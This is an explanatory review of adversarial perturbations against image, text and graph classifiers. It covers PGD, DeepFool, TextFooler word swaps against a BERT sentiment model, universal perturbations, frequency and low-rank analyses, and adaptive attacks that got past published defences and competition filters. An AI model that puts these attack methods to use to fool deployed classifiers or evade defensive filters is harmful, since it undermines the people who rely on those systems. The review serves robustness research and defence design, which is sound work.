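# What successful adversarial perturbations have in common, and whether defences can be built on it

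## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what would count as a shared property?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer while the correct answer stays the same. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the problem to before deep learning, back to 1988 and to 2004 papers on linear spam filters. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to compute such changes for neural networks and simpler classifiers. If successful perturbations share a property, a defender might use it to detect attacks, undo them or train a model that is harder to fool. How well these defences can work depends on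 where the shared property comes from.

Most experiments assume that the perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) states this assumption explicitly for text, taking the true label of the altered sentence to be that of the original. Researchers limit the change instead of checking each case by hand, and assume that a small enough change preserves the correct answer. This limit is the attacker's budget, and it takes a different form in each kind of data.

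### Pixels, words and edges

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, three per pixel. A perturbation is a second list of 3,072 numbers that the attacker adds to the first. Its size can be measured by the max norm, which is the largest change to any single value, by the Euclidean norm, which is the list's length as a vector, or by the number of pixels changed. A common limit is a max norm of 8/255, or eight brightness steps in an 8-bit image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies the max norm by the precision of the camera. Because an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, a sensible classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. Limits well above 1/255 are also in use, and the argument for those is that people would barely notice the change.

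Norms only roughly measure how noticeable a change is to a person. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that bends an image slightly instead of recolouring it. The classifier labelled a handwritten 5 with a thickened top stroke as a 3. Bending moves an edge by about a pixel, which a person hardly sees, but the pixel values along that edge may change from black to white.

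Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because no word lies halfway between "perfect" and "spotless". An attacker instead swaps whole words or edits characters, and keeps the change small by following rules meant to preserve meaning. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library that reimplements 16 published attacks, gives an example using a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT. The classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but when "Spotless" replaces "Perfect", it rates the phrase negative with 100% confidence. The attack that found this swap, TextFooler, accepts a substitute only if the two words are close together in a word embedding (a map that places words of similar use near each other), they are the same part of speech, and a sentence encoder scores the old and new sentences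 as similar. Character-level attacks insert, delete or swap letters, and some cap the number of edits. None of these rules measures meaning directly, so a substitution can pass all of them and still change how a reader would understand the sentence.

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them, for instance papers and their citations, or the customers of a bank and the payments between them. Each node carries some features, and the usual task is to assign every node a class when only some of the classes are known. A graph neural network does this by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. In the widely used graph convolutional network, one layer computes

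$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\, H^{(l)}\, W^{l}\right).$$

The matrix $H^{(l)}$ has one row of numbers per node, and the first such matrix contains the features. The matrix $\hat{A}$ comes from the edges, and multiplying by it mixes each node's row with those of its neighbours. The matrix $W^{l}$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. After two layers, a node's predicted class depends on everything within two links of it. Mixing helps most where linked nodes tend to share a class, which is called homophily.

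An attacker on a graph adds or deletes edges, or alters node features, and the budget counts these changes. Edges matter so much because, in the layer formula, one false edge brings an unrelated node's features directly into the target's row, without any change to the target's own features. Xu and colleagues cite work in which a couple of edges were enough to mislead the network. They also remark that similarity between images is intuitive to an observer. A person cannot look at a graph of ten thousand nodes and judge whether it is "the same" as before, so "small" has to be defined by a count of edges.

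### The parts of an attack

These attacks look unlike one another, yet they share a skeleton. In 2019 Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, in *The Attack Generator*, split an attack into a constrained optimisation problem and a method that searches for an approximate solution. The problem itself consists of an objective and a constraint:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Obj}(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta \in A,$$

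where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $A$ is the set of perturbations that the rules admit. Morris and colleagues use four components for text (goal function, transformation, constraints, search method), and they fit the same scheme, as the transformation and the constraints together fix $A$.

The objective can take two forms. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. Other attacks set a size limit and look for the perturbation within it that most increases the model's loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. Assion and colleagues point out that one can either cap the perturbation's size or add a penalty for size to the objective, and that with a suitable weight the two lead to similar solutions. But an attack that minimises size stops just past the point where the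 answer changes, while one that maximises loss continues until it reaches the size limit. Two studies of successful perturbations may therefore disagree about, for example, how confident the fooled model is, only because their attacks had different objectives. The objective can also average over many inputs, which produces a universal perturbation, a single fixed change that causes errors on many different images.

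For images the standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the loss gives, for each input value, the direction in which a small shift raises the loss and how steeply. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right),$$

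in which $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $y$ the correct label and $S$ the set of allowed perturbations. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, takes the sign of the gradient, moves every value by the same small amount $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign, and then applies the projection $\Pi$, which for a max-norm budget just clips any value that has strayed too far from the original. Then the attacker repeats. A single step that uses the whole budget at once is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

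Such a search may not find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjecture that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better, though they say a far higher, isolated peak might exist that gradient methods rarely reach.

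Words cannot be changed gradually, and trying every combination of substitutes is impractical. Yoo and colleagues calculate that a text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes for each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions, or about $7 \times 10^{20}$ for 20 words and 10 substitutes. A greedy search instead changes one word at a time. At each step it tries every permitted substitution at every position, scores each result by one minus the probability that the model still gives to the correct label, and keeps the one with the highest score. It repeats this until the model misclassifies the text or no words remain to be replaced. A faster version first ranks the words, for example by how far the correct label's probability falls when each is deleted, and then replaces them in that order.

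Yoo and colleagues ran these methods and several others against BERT on Yelp reviews. With substitutes from HowNet, a lexical database, the full greedy search fooled the model on 93.2% of reviews and needed 3,668 queries on average. A ranked search succeeded on 92.3% with 344 queries. Taking the words in random order still succeeded on 72.3%, so ranking helps a good deal but isn't necessary. The constraint on substitutions had a larger effect than the search method. When the substitutes came from a word embedding, with an extra limit on how far apart the two words could lie, the same greedy search succeeded on only 39.5% of reviews, and ten variants of search method ranged from 29.9% to 47.2%. A statistic about successful text attacks therefore depends largely on which substitutions the researchers allowed.

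### What the attacker knows, and when the attack happens

PGD needs gradients, and computing them directly requires access to the model's internals. An attack with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption but defend it as a way to test against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker either sees only the model's outputs, which may include confidence scores or just the final label, or sees nothing and works from a substitute model. An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by slightly raising and then lowering a single pixel value and comparing the two scores. Repeating this for every value in a 3,072-value image takes 6,144 queries per gradient. Vassilev and colleagues report that better methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries for the entire attack.

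The substitute route depends on transfer, which occurs when a perturbation made for one model also fools another. Xu and colleagues describe a procedure in which the attacker collects some inputs, has the victim model label them, and trains a model of similar design on the result. The attacker then enlarges the collection, retrains, and runs a white-box attack on the copy. Many of the resulting perturbations also fool the original. This is the most direct sign that successful perturbations share something, because the attacker never used the victim's gradients.

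Attacks also differ in aim and timing. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one, as when a fraudster wants a credit model to return "reliable client". Evasion attacks alter the input to a trained model, while poisoning attacks alter the training data so that the model learns something false. This distinction is less clear for graphs, because the nodes with known classes and the nodes to be classified are usually in the same graph during training. Inserting an edge before training therefore affects both what the model learns and the input it later classifies, which Xu and colleagues give as the reason poisoning is so common in work on graphs.

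An attacker may know every weight of a network but not know that a filter cleans its inputs. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence as well as the model, for instance to search for a perturbation that survives the filter. Vassilev and colleagues report that one team got past 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, and recommend that anyone proposing a defence build an adaptive attack against it rather than rely on well-known attacks.

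### A linear example

The arithmetic of adversarial perturbations is easiest to follow in a simple linear classifier. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of 3,072 pixel values by a weight and adds the results to a constant, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. It answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If a picture of a cat scores 0.5, its margin, meaning the distance of its score from zero, is 0.5.

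An attacker now shifts every value by 8/255, about 0.031, in the direction that lowers the score, which is down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. (We ignore values already at the end of the scale.) Each shift lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.031, or roughly 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by 0.96. The score falls from 0.5 to −0.46, so the classifier outputs "dog".

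If the same shifts are given random signs, they mostly cancel. Their average total effect is zero, and its typical size is the effect of one shift times the square root of 3,072, or about 0.017. The chosen pattern is thus about 55 times as strong as a random one of the same size. A random pattern would need shifts of about 0.9 per value, almost the entire range from black to white, for its typical effect to reach the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues generalise this: with $n$ inputs, weights of average size $m$ and shifts of size $\epsilon$, the aligned change is $\epsilon m n$, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs while the max norm of the perturbation stays the same. They tested this on a real linear model, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Under a max-norm shift of 0.25, its error rose to 99%.

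How small can a successful perturbation be? To bring the score down to zero, a perturbation $r$ must satisfy $w \cdot r = -f(x)$. The product $w \cdot r$ can never exceed the length of $w$ times the length of $r$ in absolute value, and it reaches that bound only when the two point along the same line. So $r$ must be at least $f(x)/\|w\|_2$ long, and the one perturbation that achieves this is

$$r_* = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w,$$

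the margin times the weights, divided by the squared length of the weights, with a minus sign because the score has to fall. Geometrically this is the perpendicular from the picture to the classifier's decision boundary, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive it in that way. In the example the squared length is 0.3072, so $r_*$ has length 0.90 and changes each value by 0.016, a little over four brightness steps. Any push beyond that, however slight, flips the answer. If the max norm is the measure of size, the smallest shift per value is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Here it happens to be the same 0.016, because all the weights are equally large.

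A deep network is nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given input. The DeepFool attack applies the formula to this approximation at the current point, moves to the resulting point, and repeats until the network's answer changes. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to move the input clear of the boundary.

### Imposed, incidental and necessary properties

If you gather a thousand perturbations that fooled this cat-and-dog classifier and look for what they have in common, you will find a mix of three kinds of thing. The distinction between them, and the names used here, are this report's own.

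An imposed property comes from the rules of the attack. All thousand perturbations keep every shift within 8/255 because the attacker discarded anything larger. Reporting that successful perturbations are small, or spread thinly over the picture, may therefore only restate the attack's budget. The property disappears under a different rule. Xu and colleagues describe an attack that can change only one pixel, but to any colour. Its perturbations are neither faint nor spread out, and it fooled a standard classifier on 63.5% of test images.

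An incidental property comes from the attacker's method, and another method within the same budget can avoid it. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by 8/255, so a detector for this uniform shift would catch every perturbation the method makes. But the attack needs only 0.5 of the available 0.96, so shifting 1,594 of the values and leaving the other 1,478 unchanged works just as well. Size can also be incidental. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured perturbations from the fast gradient sign method at 4.7% of the length of the image, and those from their own method at 0.19%.

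A property is necessary if every successful attack within the budget has it. For the linear classifier, the perturbation must satisfy $w \cdot r \le -0.5$. Combined with the budget of 8/255, this forces every successful perturbation to lie within about 59 degrees of the direction $-w$, whereas a random one would be very close to 90 degrees from it. Successful perturbations need not resemble each other, though. Two attackers who each shift 1,594 values can choose sets that overlap in only 116, which makes their perturbations nearly perpendicular. Comparing the two directly would therefore miss the property they share.

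In a real network, the necessary properties are much harder to find. Mądry and colleagues compared many perturbations that PGD found around a single image. These were also nearly at right angles to one another, about as far apart as random points within the budget, and some pointed against the gradient at the original image. The researchers concluded that an earlier account, which confined adversarial perturbations to a small subspace, misses much of their variety. This also suggests that agreement with the gradient at the starting point, which is necessary in a linear model, is common but not necessary in a network.

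A lasting defence has to rely on a necessary property, because attackers adapt, and they cannot remove a necessary property without losing the attack. If they learn that a detector looks for uniform shifts, they will stop making uniform shifts. Outside a laboratory, they also have no reason to respect an imposed budget. Xu and colleagues describe attackers who generate a misleading picture from scratch, with no original to stay close to, and get past defences that had worked against small perturbations. One successful attack without a property is enough to show that the property is incidental, but showing that it is necessary requires an argument that covers every perturbation in the budget. For the linear model, that argument takes one line of algebra. For networks, exact verification methods can settle the question for a given image, but the early ones that Xu and colleagues review are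 too slow for large networks.

Even a property proven necessary for a perturbation to succeed may be useless to a detector. The defender of the linear classifier receives only the sum of picture and perturbation, and a perturbed cat picture can have the same score, −0.46, as an unaltered dog picture. The property is still useful as a condition on the model. If a picture's margin exceeds the budget times the sum of the absolute weights (0.96 in the example), no perturbation within the budget can change the answer, whatever the attacker knows. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs perturbed to fool it as it learns, pushes towards wider margins of this kind.

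## What do perturbations that fool image classifiers have in common?

Researchers studying image classifiers have made three main claims about successful perturbations: that they are confined to a few of the possible directions, that they consist of fine detail rather than broad patterns, and that they contain traces of objects a person could recognise. Each claim has some experimental support, but it is harder to establish whether an attacker who knew of one of these properties could make a successful perturbation without it.

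### Few directions

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker can push it in that many independent directions. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that successful perturbations use far fewer. Their argument rests on the Jacobian, a table of sensitivities. A classifier with $C$ classes turns an image of $d$ values into $C$ scores, and its Jacobian $J(x)$ has one row per class and one column per input value. Each entry gives the rate at which that class's score changes as that value increases. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the new scores are therefore roughly

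$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta.$$

Let $y$ be the correct class and $k$ its closest rival. The attack succeeds once the score of $k$ reaches that of $y$. Under this approximation, that requires $w \cdot \delta \ge m$, where $w = J_k(x) - J_y(x)$ is the difference between two rows of the Jacobian and $m = f_y(x) - f_k(x)$ is the margin. The shortest perturbation that meets this condition is the perpendicular that DeepFool computes, with $w$ in place of the weights of a linear classifier.

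This perpendicular lies in the row space of the Jacobian, the set of all weighted sums of its rows, which has at most $C$ dimensions because there are $C$ rows. Each gradient that PGD follows is also a weighted sum of the rows of the Jacobian at the current image. By the chain rule, the gradient at step $t$ is $J(x+\delta_t)^{\top} v_t$, where $v_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, each gradient therefore lies in a subspace of at most 1,000 dimensions within the 150,528-dimensional input space.

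The algebra is sound, but it doesn't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that perturbations are inherently low-rank. Any single vector, even random noise, lies in a one-dimensional space, so a claim that perturbations occupy few dimensions is informative only if it concerns a collection of them or a subspace that can be identified in advance. The Jacobian also differs between images, so a limit of 1,000 dimensions for each image doesn't apply to the perturbations of many images taken together. Even for one image, the Jacobian changes as the attack proceeds, because the network is only piecewise linear. After $T$ steps, the total perturbation may lie anywhere in a space of up to $T \times C$ dimensions, where $C$ is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, this upper limit is large enough to cover the whole input space after 151 steps.

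The usual max-norm version of PGD can leave the row space at its first step, because it moves along the sign of the gradient. For example, if an image had two values and the row space were the line through the origin and (3, 1), a gradient of (3, 1) would produce a step along (1, 1), which isn't on the line.

Liu and colleagues also took measurements, running PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 random images in each of several settings: three network designs on ImageNet, an adversarially trained network, and a network trained on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. The Carlini-Wagner attack finds small perturbations because its objective includes the perturbation's size. They treated each colour channel as a matrix and computed its singular values, which are the weights when the matrix is written as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. A matrix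 with few sizeable singular values is close to low rank. About 70% of the relative changes in singular values were near zero on ImageNet and about 80% on CUB-200, and they clustered still more tightly for the adversarially trained network. Liu and colleagues suggest that the share is higher on CUB-200 because a network that only tells birds apart relies on a narrower set of features.

The rank of a colour channel doesn't measure how many directions perturbations occupy. Perturbations that each alter one pixel of one channel all have rank one as matrices, the lowest possible, yet there are 50,176 of them, all perpendicular to one another, and together they span every direction the channel has. A picture of random noise almost always has the full rank of 224, although all its fainter and stronger copies lie on a single line. The histograms therefore provide little evidence for or against the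 Jacobian argument. Part of the clustering near zero may also follow from the perturbation budget. No singular value of an image can change by more than the largest singular value of the perturbation, so a faint perturbation barely changes the large ones, whatever its structure.

Liu and colleagues also rebuilt Carlini-Wagner perturbations from only the top 20% of their singular values. The rebuilt perturbations had a median length of 2.44, against 2.27 for the originals. Discarding singular values can only shorten a perturbation, so the rebuilt versions were presumably scaled up until they worked. If so, an attacker can restrict a perturbation to a low-rank layout by making it about 7% longer, but the original perturbations did not have this layout.

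Their black-box attack gives better evidence that directions recur. They computed gradients of a reference model on a separate set of images and used them to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. They then limited existing attacks that try random directions to those the autoencoder could produce. With HopSkipJump, an attack that sees only the predicted label, this reduced the median perturbation needed to fool a vision transformer on ImageNet from 1.63 to 1.07. The useful directions must overlap to some extent, since the reference model and its images were different from the attacked model and its images.

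### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation tests for shared directions more directly, because one fixed vector has to fool the model on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) start from a perturbation of zero and go through a set of training images. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, they compute the smallest addition that would move that image across the decision boundary, add it, and project the total back within the size limit. They repeat this until the perturbation fools the model on a chosen share of the set.

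Using 10,000 training images and changing each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255, the method produced perturbations that changed the predicted label of 77.8% to 93.7% of unseen ImageNet pictures, depending on which of six networks they attacked. On GoogLeNet, 500 training images, fewer than one per class, were enough to fool the network on more than 30% of new pictures. The networks tended to assign the altered pictures to a few classes, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesise that these classes occupy large regions of the input space.

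To see why one vector fools the network on so many images, the researchers computed the smallest successful perturbation for each of many images, scaled each to length one, and made them the columns of a matrix. The rank of this matrix, unlike that of a colour channel, reflects directions shared across images. On the network CaffeNet, its singular values fell quickly, whereas those of a matrix with random columns fell slowly. The researchers then drew a random vector from the space of the first 100 singular vectors and gave it a length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of images they had not used to find the space. A random vector of the same length from the whole input space fooled it on 10%, and the universal perturbation on 85%. A space of about 100 dimensions, out of some 150,000, therefore accounts for a good deal of the network's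 vulnerability, though the choice of direction within it still matters.

A network can have several universal perturbations that point in very different directions, so a defender cannot simply block one direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reshuffled the training images and obtained five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet that looked alike but were at least 84 degrees apart. They also retrained another network, VGG-F, on images that carried universal perturbations from a pool of ten. A new universal perturbation still fooled the retrained network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round of retraining the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds brought no improvement.

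In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) connect these shared directions to the Jacobian by building universal perturbations from singular vectors of the Jacobians of a network's hidden layers. These vectors are the input directions that change a layer's output the most. Because the perturbations work across images, the Jacobians at different images must have sensitive directions in common. The limit of $C$ dimensions per image does not imply this overlap, so it had to be found by experiment on trained networks.

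It also depends on how the network was trained. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) built a matrix of perturbations for individual images and drew random vectors from the span of its first five singular vectors. These vectors fooled ordinary networks on 36% of images on average, but adversarially trained networks on only 1.7%. Part of the drop must occur because adversarially trained networks are more robust to perturbations of any kind, but Gupta and colleagues take the result to mean that the perturbations that fool these networks no longer share directions.

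### Fine detail or broad patterns?

Perturbations against ordinary networks often look like static, which suggests that they consist of high frequencies. One can write any picture as a sum of wave patterns, from slow waves that brighten or darken whole areas to rapid ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. For a row of $N$ pixels with values $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the discrete cosine transform gives the weight of wave $k$ as

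$$g[k] = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is a scaling constant. Wave 0 captures the average brightness, and a larger $k$ means a faster alternation. For a picture one applies the transform along both rows and columns. It loses no information, so a researcher can transform a perturbation, set some of the weights to zero and transform it back, which leaves a perturbation made only of low frequencies, or only of high ones. The Fourier transform splits a picture into waves in much the same way.

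Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, report that perturbations fooling ordinarily trained networks contain more high-frequency content, and that adversarial training shifts them towards low frequencies. They also give a reason fine detail might be a weak point. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures containing only high frequencies reached about 50% accuracy, although a person can see almost nothing in such pictures. A network that has learned from these patterns will respond when an attacker alters them.

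Yin and colleagues then tested sensitivity to individual frequencies by adding a single wave pattern of fixed strength to test images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies and somewhat more at the lowest. On ImageNet, some single waves pushed the error rate above 90%, which makes them crude universal perturbations that require no knowledge of the network. These waves show which frequencies a network is sensitive to, but they were not optimised to raise the loss, and an attacker who optimises may favour other frequencies.

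Adversarial perturbations can succeed without high frequencies. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) showed this in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, using a variant of PGD with momentum on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They masked the perturbation's cosine transform while the attack ran, so that it optimised only the frequencies they kept. One mask kept the lowest 128 by 128 components out of 299 by 299, or 18.3% of the total. Other masks kept high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies. The low-frequency attack beat all of these in every setting, so its success did not come merely from having a smaller space to search.

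The low-frequency attack's advantage over the unrestricted attack depended on the target. Against NasNet, an undefended network, restricting the attack to low frequencies weakened it. Sharma and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained network, alone and behind the input filters of the four best defences from a 2017 competition. These filters included a trained denoiser, random resizing and median smoothing. The defences had worked because attackers happened to use high frequencies. When perturbations were computed on the unfiltered network and then put through the filters, the low-frequency ones beat the unrestricted ones by large margins. Against the winning entry, the low-frequency perturbations succeeded exactly as often as they did against the same network with no filter.

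Sharma and colleagues found that their low-frequency perturbations were visible at the competition's max-norm limit of 16/255, although the limit is meant to keep perturbations hard to see. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021), which used 4/255 in its ImageNet experiments, reports that people do not notice low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets.

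Sharma and colleagues also cite earlier work in which restricting a label-only black-box attack to low frequencies reduced the number of queries it needed. This offers another explanation for Liu and colleagues' autoencoder result. The learned directions may help partly because they are smooth, since smoothness alone makes a search more efficient.

Maiya and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to the choice of dataset. They averaged the frequency content of PGD attacks on the validation images of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the attacks concentrated on high frequencies, and adversarial training moved them lower, as Yin and colleagues had reported. For the other two datasets, attacks on ordinary networks already lay in the low to middle range, and adversarial training only concentrated them further. Attacks confined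 to one frequency at a time followed the same trends. The ImageNet pattern remained when Maiya and colleagues shrank the images and retrained, which counts against Sharma and colleagues' explanation that CIFAR-10 behaves differently because its images are tiny. The pattern also held with another network design and with a Euclidean budget.

The early belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency came largely from defences that blur or compress an image, which removes fine detail and at first seemed to stop attacks. Maiya and colleagues object that the opposite test, removing low frequencies, isn't possible because these carry much of what identifies the object, so removing them ruins the classifier along with the attack. They instead removed frequencies at random during training and tested the networks on normal images. Dropping 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies reduced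 accuracy by about 2% for the CIFAR-10 network, 10% for the TinyImageNet network and 35% for the ImageNet network. The CIFAR-10 network, which relied least on low frequencies, was also the one whose perturbations avoided them. Perturbations therefore seem to concentrate in the frequencies a network relies on.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) varies the network while holding the dataset fixed, and its results fit this account. It compares ordinary networks with ones that take more of their information from low frequencies, and finds that the perturbations that fool these networks are also concentrated at low frequencies. Unlike Maiya and colleagues, it finds that ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sensitive to both low and high frequencies, and that a perturbation keeps much of its effect after a filter removes either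 range. On Tiny ImageNet, low frequencies account for most of the effect. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024), which reviews the contradictory findings, cites recent attacks that became stronger by targeting low and high frequencies together.

Training a network against perturbations in one part of the frequency spectrum also changes which frequencies it is vulnerable to. Maiya and colleagues trained 64 networks per dataset, each on perturbations of a single frequency. Each network resisted attacks at the frequency it was trained on, and training on middle or high frequencies protected against a wider range than training on low ones. Some researchers have nonetheless built detectors that rely on frequency patterns, but these work only if the attacker leaves those patterns in place.

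### Recognisable objects

A single perturbation usually looks meaningless even when magnified. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, propose that it contains recognisable features that noise obscures, and only some of them, since each network has learned only part of what identifies an object. If the noise differs from network to network and the features don't, averaging should bring the features out. They therefore computed

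$$V(x) = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} V_i\big(x + N_{ij}\big),$$

where $V_i$ is the perturbation made against network $i$ and $N_{ij}$ is a little random noise added to the picture. With 270 networks and 10 noisy copies, each ImageNet picture yielded 2,700 perturbations to average. They used 200 pictures from 20 classes and ran further experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

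In untargeted attacks, the average perturbation resembled a negative of the object, such as the outline of a shark or the shape of a frog. Adding this negative lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object, which Menn and colleagues call masking. Masking appeared with three attacks that use gradients (an iterated form of the fast gradient sign method, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool) and with two that search by trial and error (the Square attack and the one-pixel attack).

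Targeted attacks more often added features from the target class, which the paper calls generation. Perturbations targeting "tiger" gave a Siamese cat orange fur, stronger stripes and orange eyes, and those targeting "cock" gave a hen a larger, redder comb. Generation was visible only between similar classes. There are many ways to make a car look more like a snake, and when the perturbations from 270 networks each use a different one, averaging cancels them out.

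To check that people could see the objects, Menn and colleagues asked participants to match each averaged perturbation from the iterated gradient attack to one of the 20 classes. Participants chose the original picture's class 80.7% of the time, where guessing would give 5%. VGG-16, a network that was not used in the averaging, matched 56% of the same perturbations to the original class. When the perturbations came from a single network, VGG-16 matched only 5.5%, about chance.

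The averaged perturbations were also strong. At a uniform size of 0.02 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, they cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), an earlier version of the study, breaks these figures down by network. Perturbations made against ResNet-50 alone, which had no recognisable content, reduced that network's accuracy to 0.0% but left the three others at 63.3% on average. The averaged perturbations left ResNet-50 at 13.0%. Averaging thus made the perturbations better at fooling networks in general but slightly worse at fooling the particular network that a white-box attacker would target.

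Menn and colleagues reply, in effect, that the content is present in each perturbation and fools the classifier even when nobody can see it. To support this, they split the averaged perturbations along the object's outline. The part inside the outline reduced accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, and the part outside only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, even though the inside covered less area. But their definition counts any change to the object's pixels as a recognisable feature. A network that relies on those pixels will be more sensitive to changes in them, whether or not the changes look like anything. The experiment therefore shows which part of the perturbation is more effective, but not that its resemblance to the object matters.

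Their comparison between attacks is more informative. Within the outlines, perturbations that different algorithms made for the same picture using one network had a cosine similarity of 0.13 to 0.31 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Averaging over networks raised the similarity to between 0.43 and 0.64. Averaging without the added noise gave 0.40 to 0.58, so the noise did not create the agreement. Different attack methods evidently find some of the same changes, mixed with a larger part that depends on the network and the method.

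Universal perturbations also contain recognisable shapes, because an attack that must work on many images keeps what helps on all of them, much as an average over networks keeps what those networks share. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared targeted universal perturbations with ordinary targeted ones, making both with PGD so that universality was the main difference. They mostly used ten broad classes from ImageNet.

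The universal perturbations contained patches that looked like birds, dogs' heads or cars. When the researchers tested 64 random patches of one perturbation separately, those that most resembled the target class were the most effective. Universal perturbations still had some effect when shifted across the image, whereas ordinary ones did no better than chance once moved by more than eight pixels. Park and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a universal perturbation can't depend on the details of any one image.

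Universal perturbations can contain visible birds, but Park and colleagues found that a network learned less from them about the classes than from ordinary perturbations. They used a method from research on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. They assigned each training picture a random class, perturbed the picture towards that class, and labelled it accordingly, so that only the perturbation connected the picture with its label. A new network trained on these pictures was then tested on normal ones. It reached 74.5% accuracy when the training set used ordinary perturbations and 23.2% when it used universal ones, where guessing gives 10%.

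When Park and colleagues optimised each perturbation over 8 pictures instead of one, accuracy fell to 57.4%. With 16 pictures it fell to 34.3%, but clear shapes emerged only from about 64. Restricting the pictures to a single class hardly helped, with accuracy at 23.9%. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks.

These results weaken part of the case for recognisable content. Menn and colleagues suggest that such content partly explains why networks can learn from these mislabelled pictures. But a network learned far less about a class from perturbations in which a person can see it than from those that look like noise. The comparison isn't exact, because one group averaged over networks and the other optimised over images. Still, most of what a network learns from an ordinary perturbation seems to be something people don't recognise.

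### Which properties could an attacker avoid?

The Jacobian argument comes closest to identifying a necessary property. Where the linear approximation holds, a successful perturbation must satisfy $w \cdot \delta \ge m$ for at least one rival class, so it needs a large enough component along that class's difference direction $w$. The rest of the perturbation can point anywhere the budget allows, so it need not lie wholly within the row space or have a low-rank layout of the colour channels. Even the component along $w$ is necessary only near the original image. Mądry and colleagues found perturbations that point against the gradient, which shows that ordinary budgets reach beyond that region.

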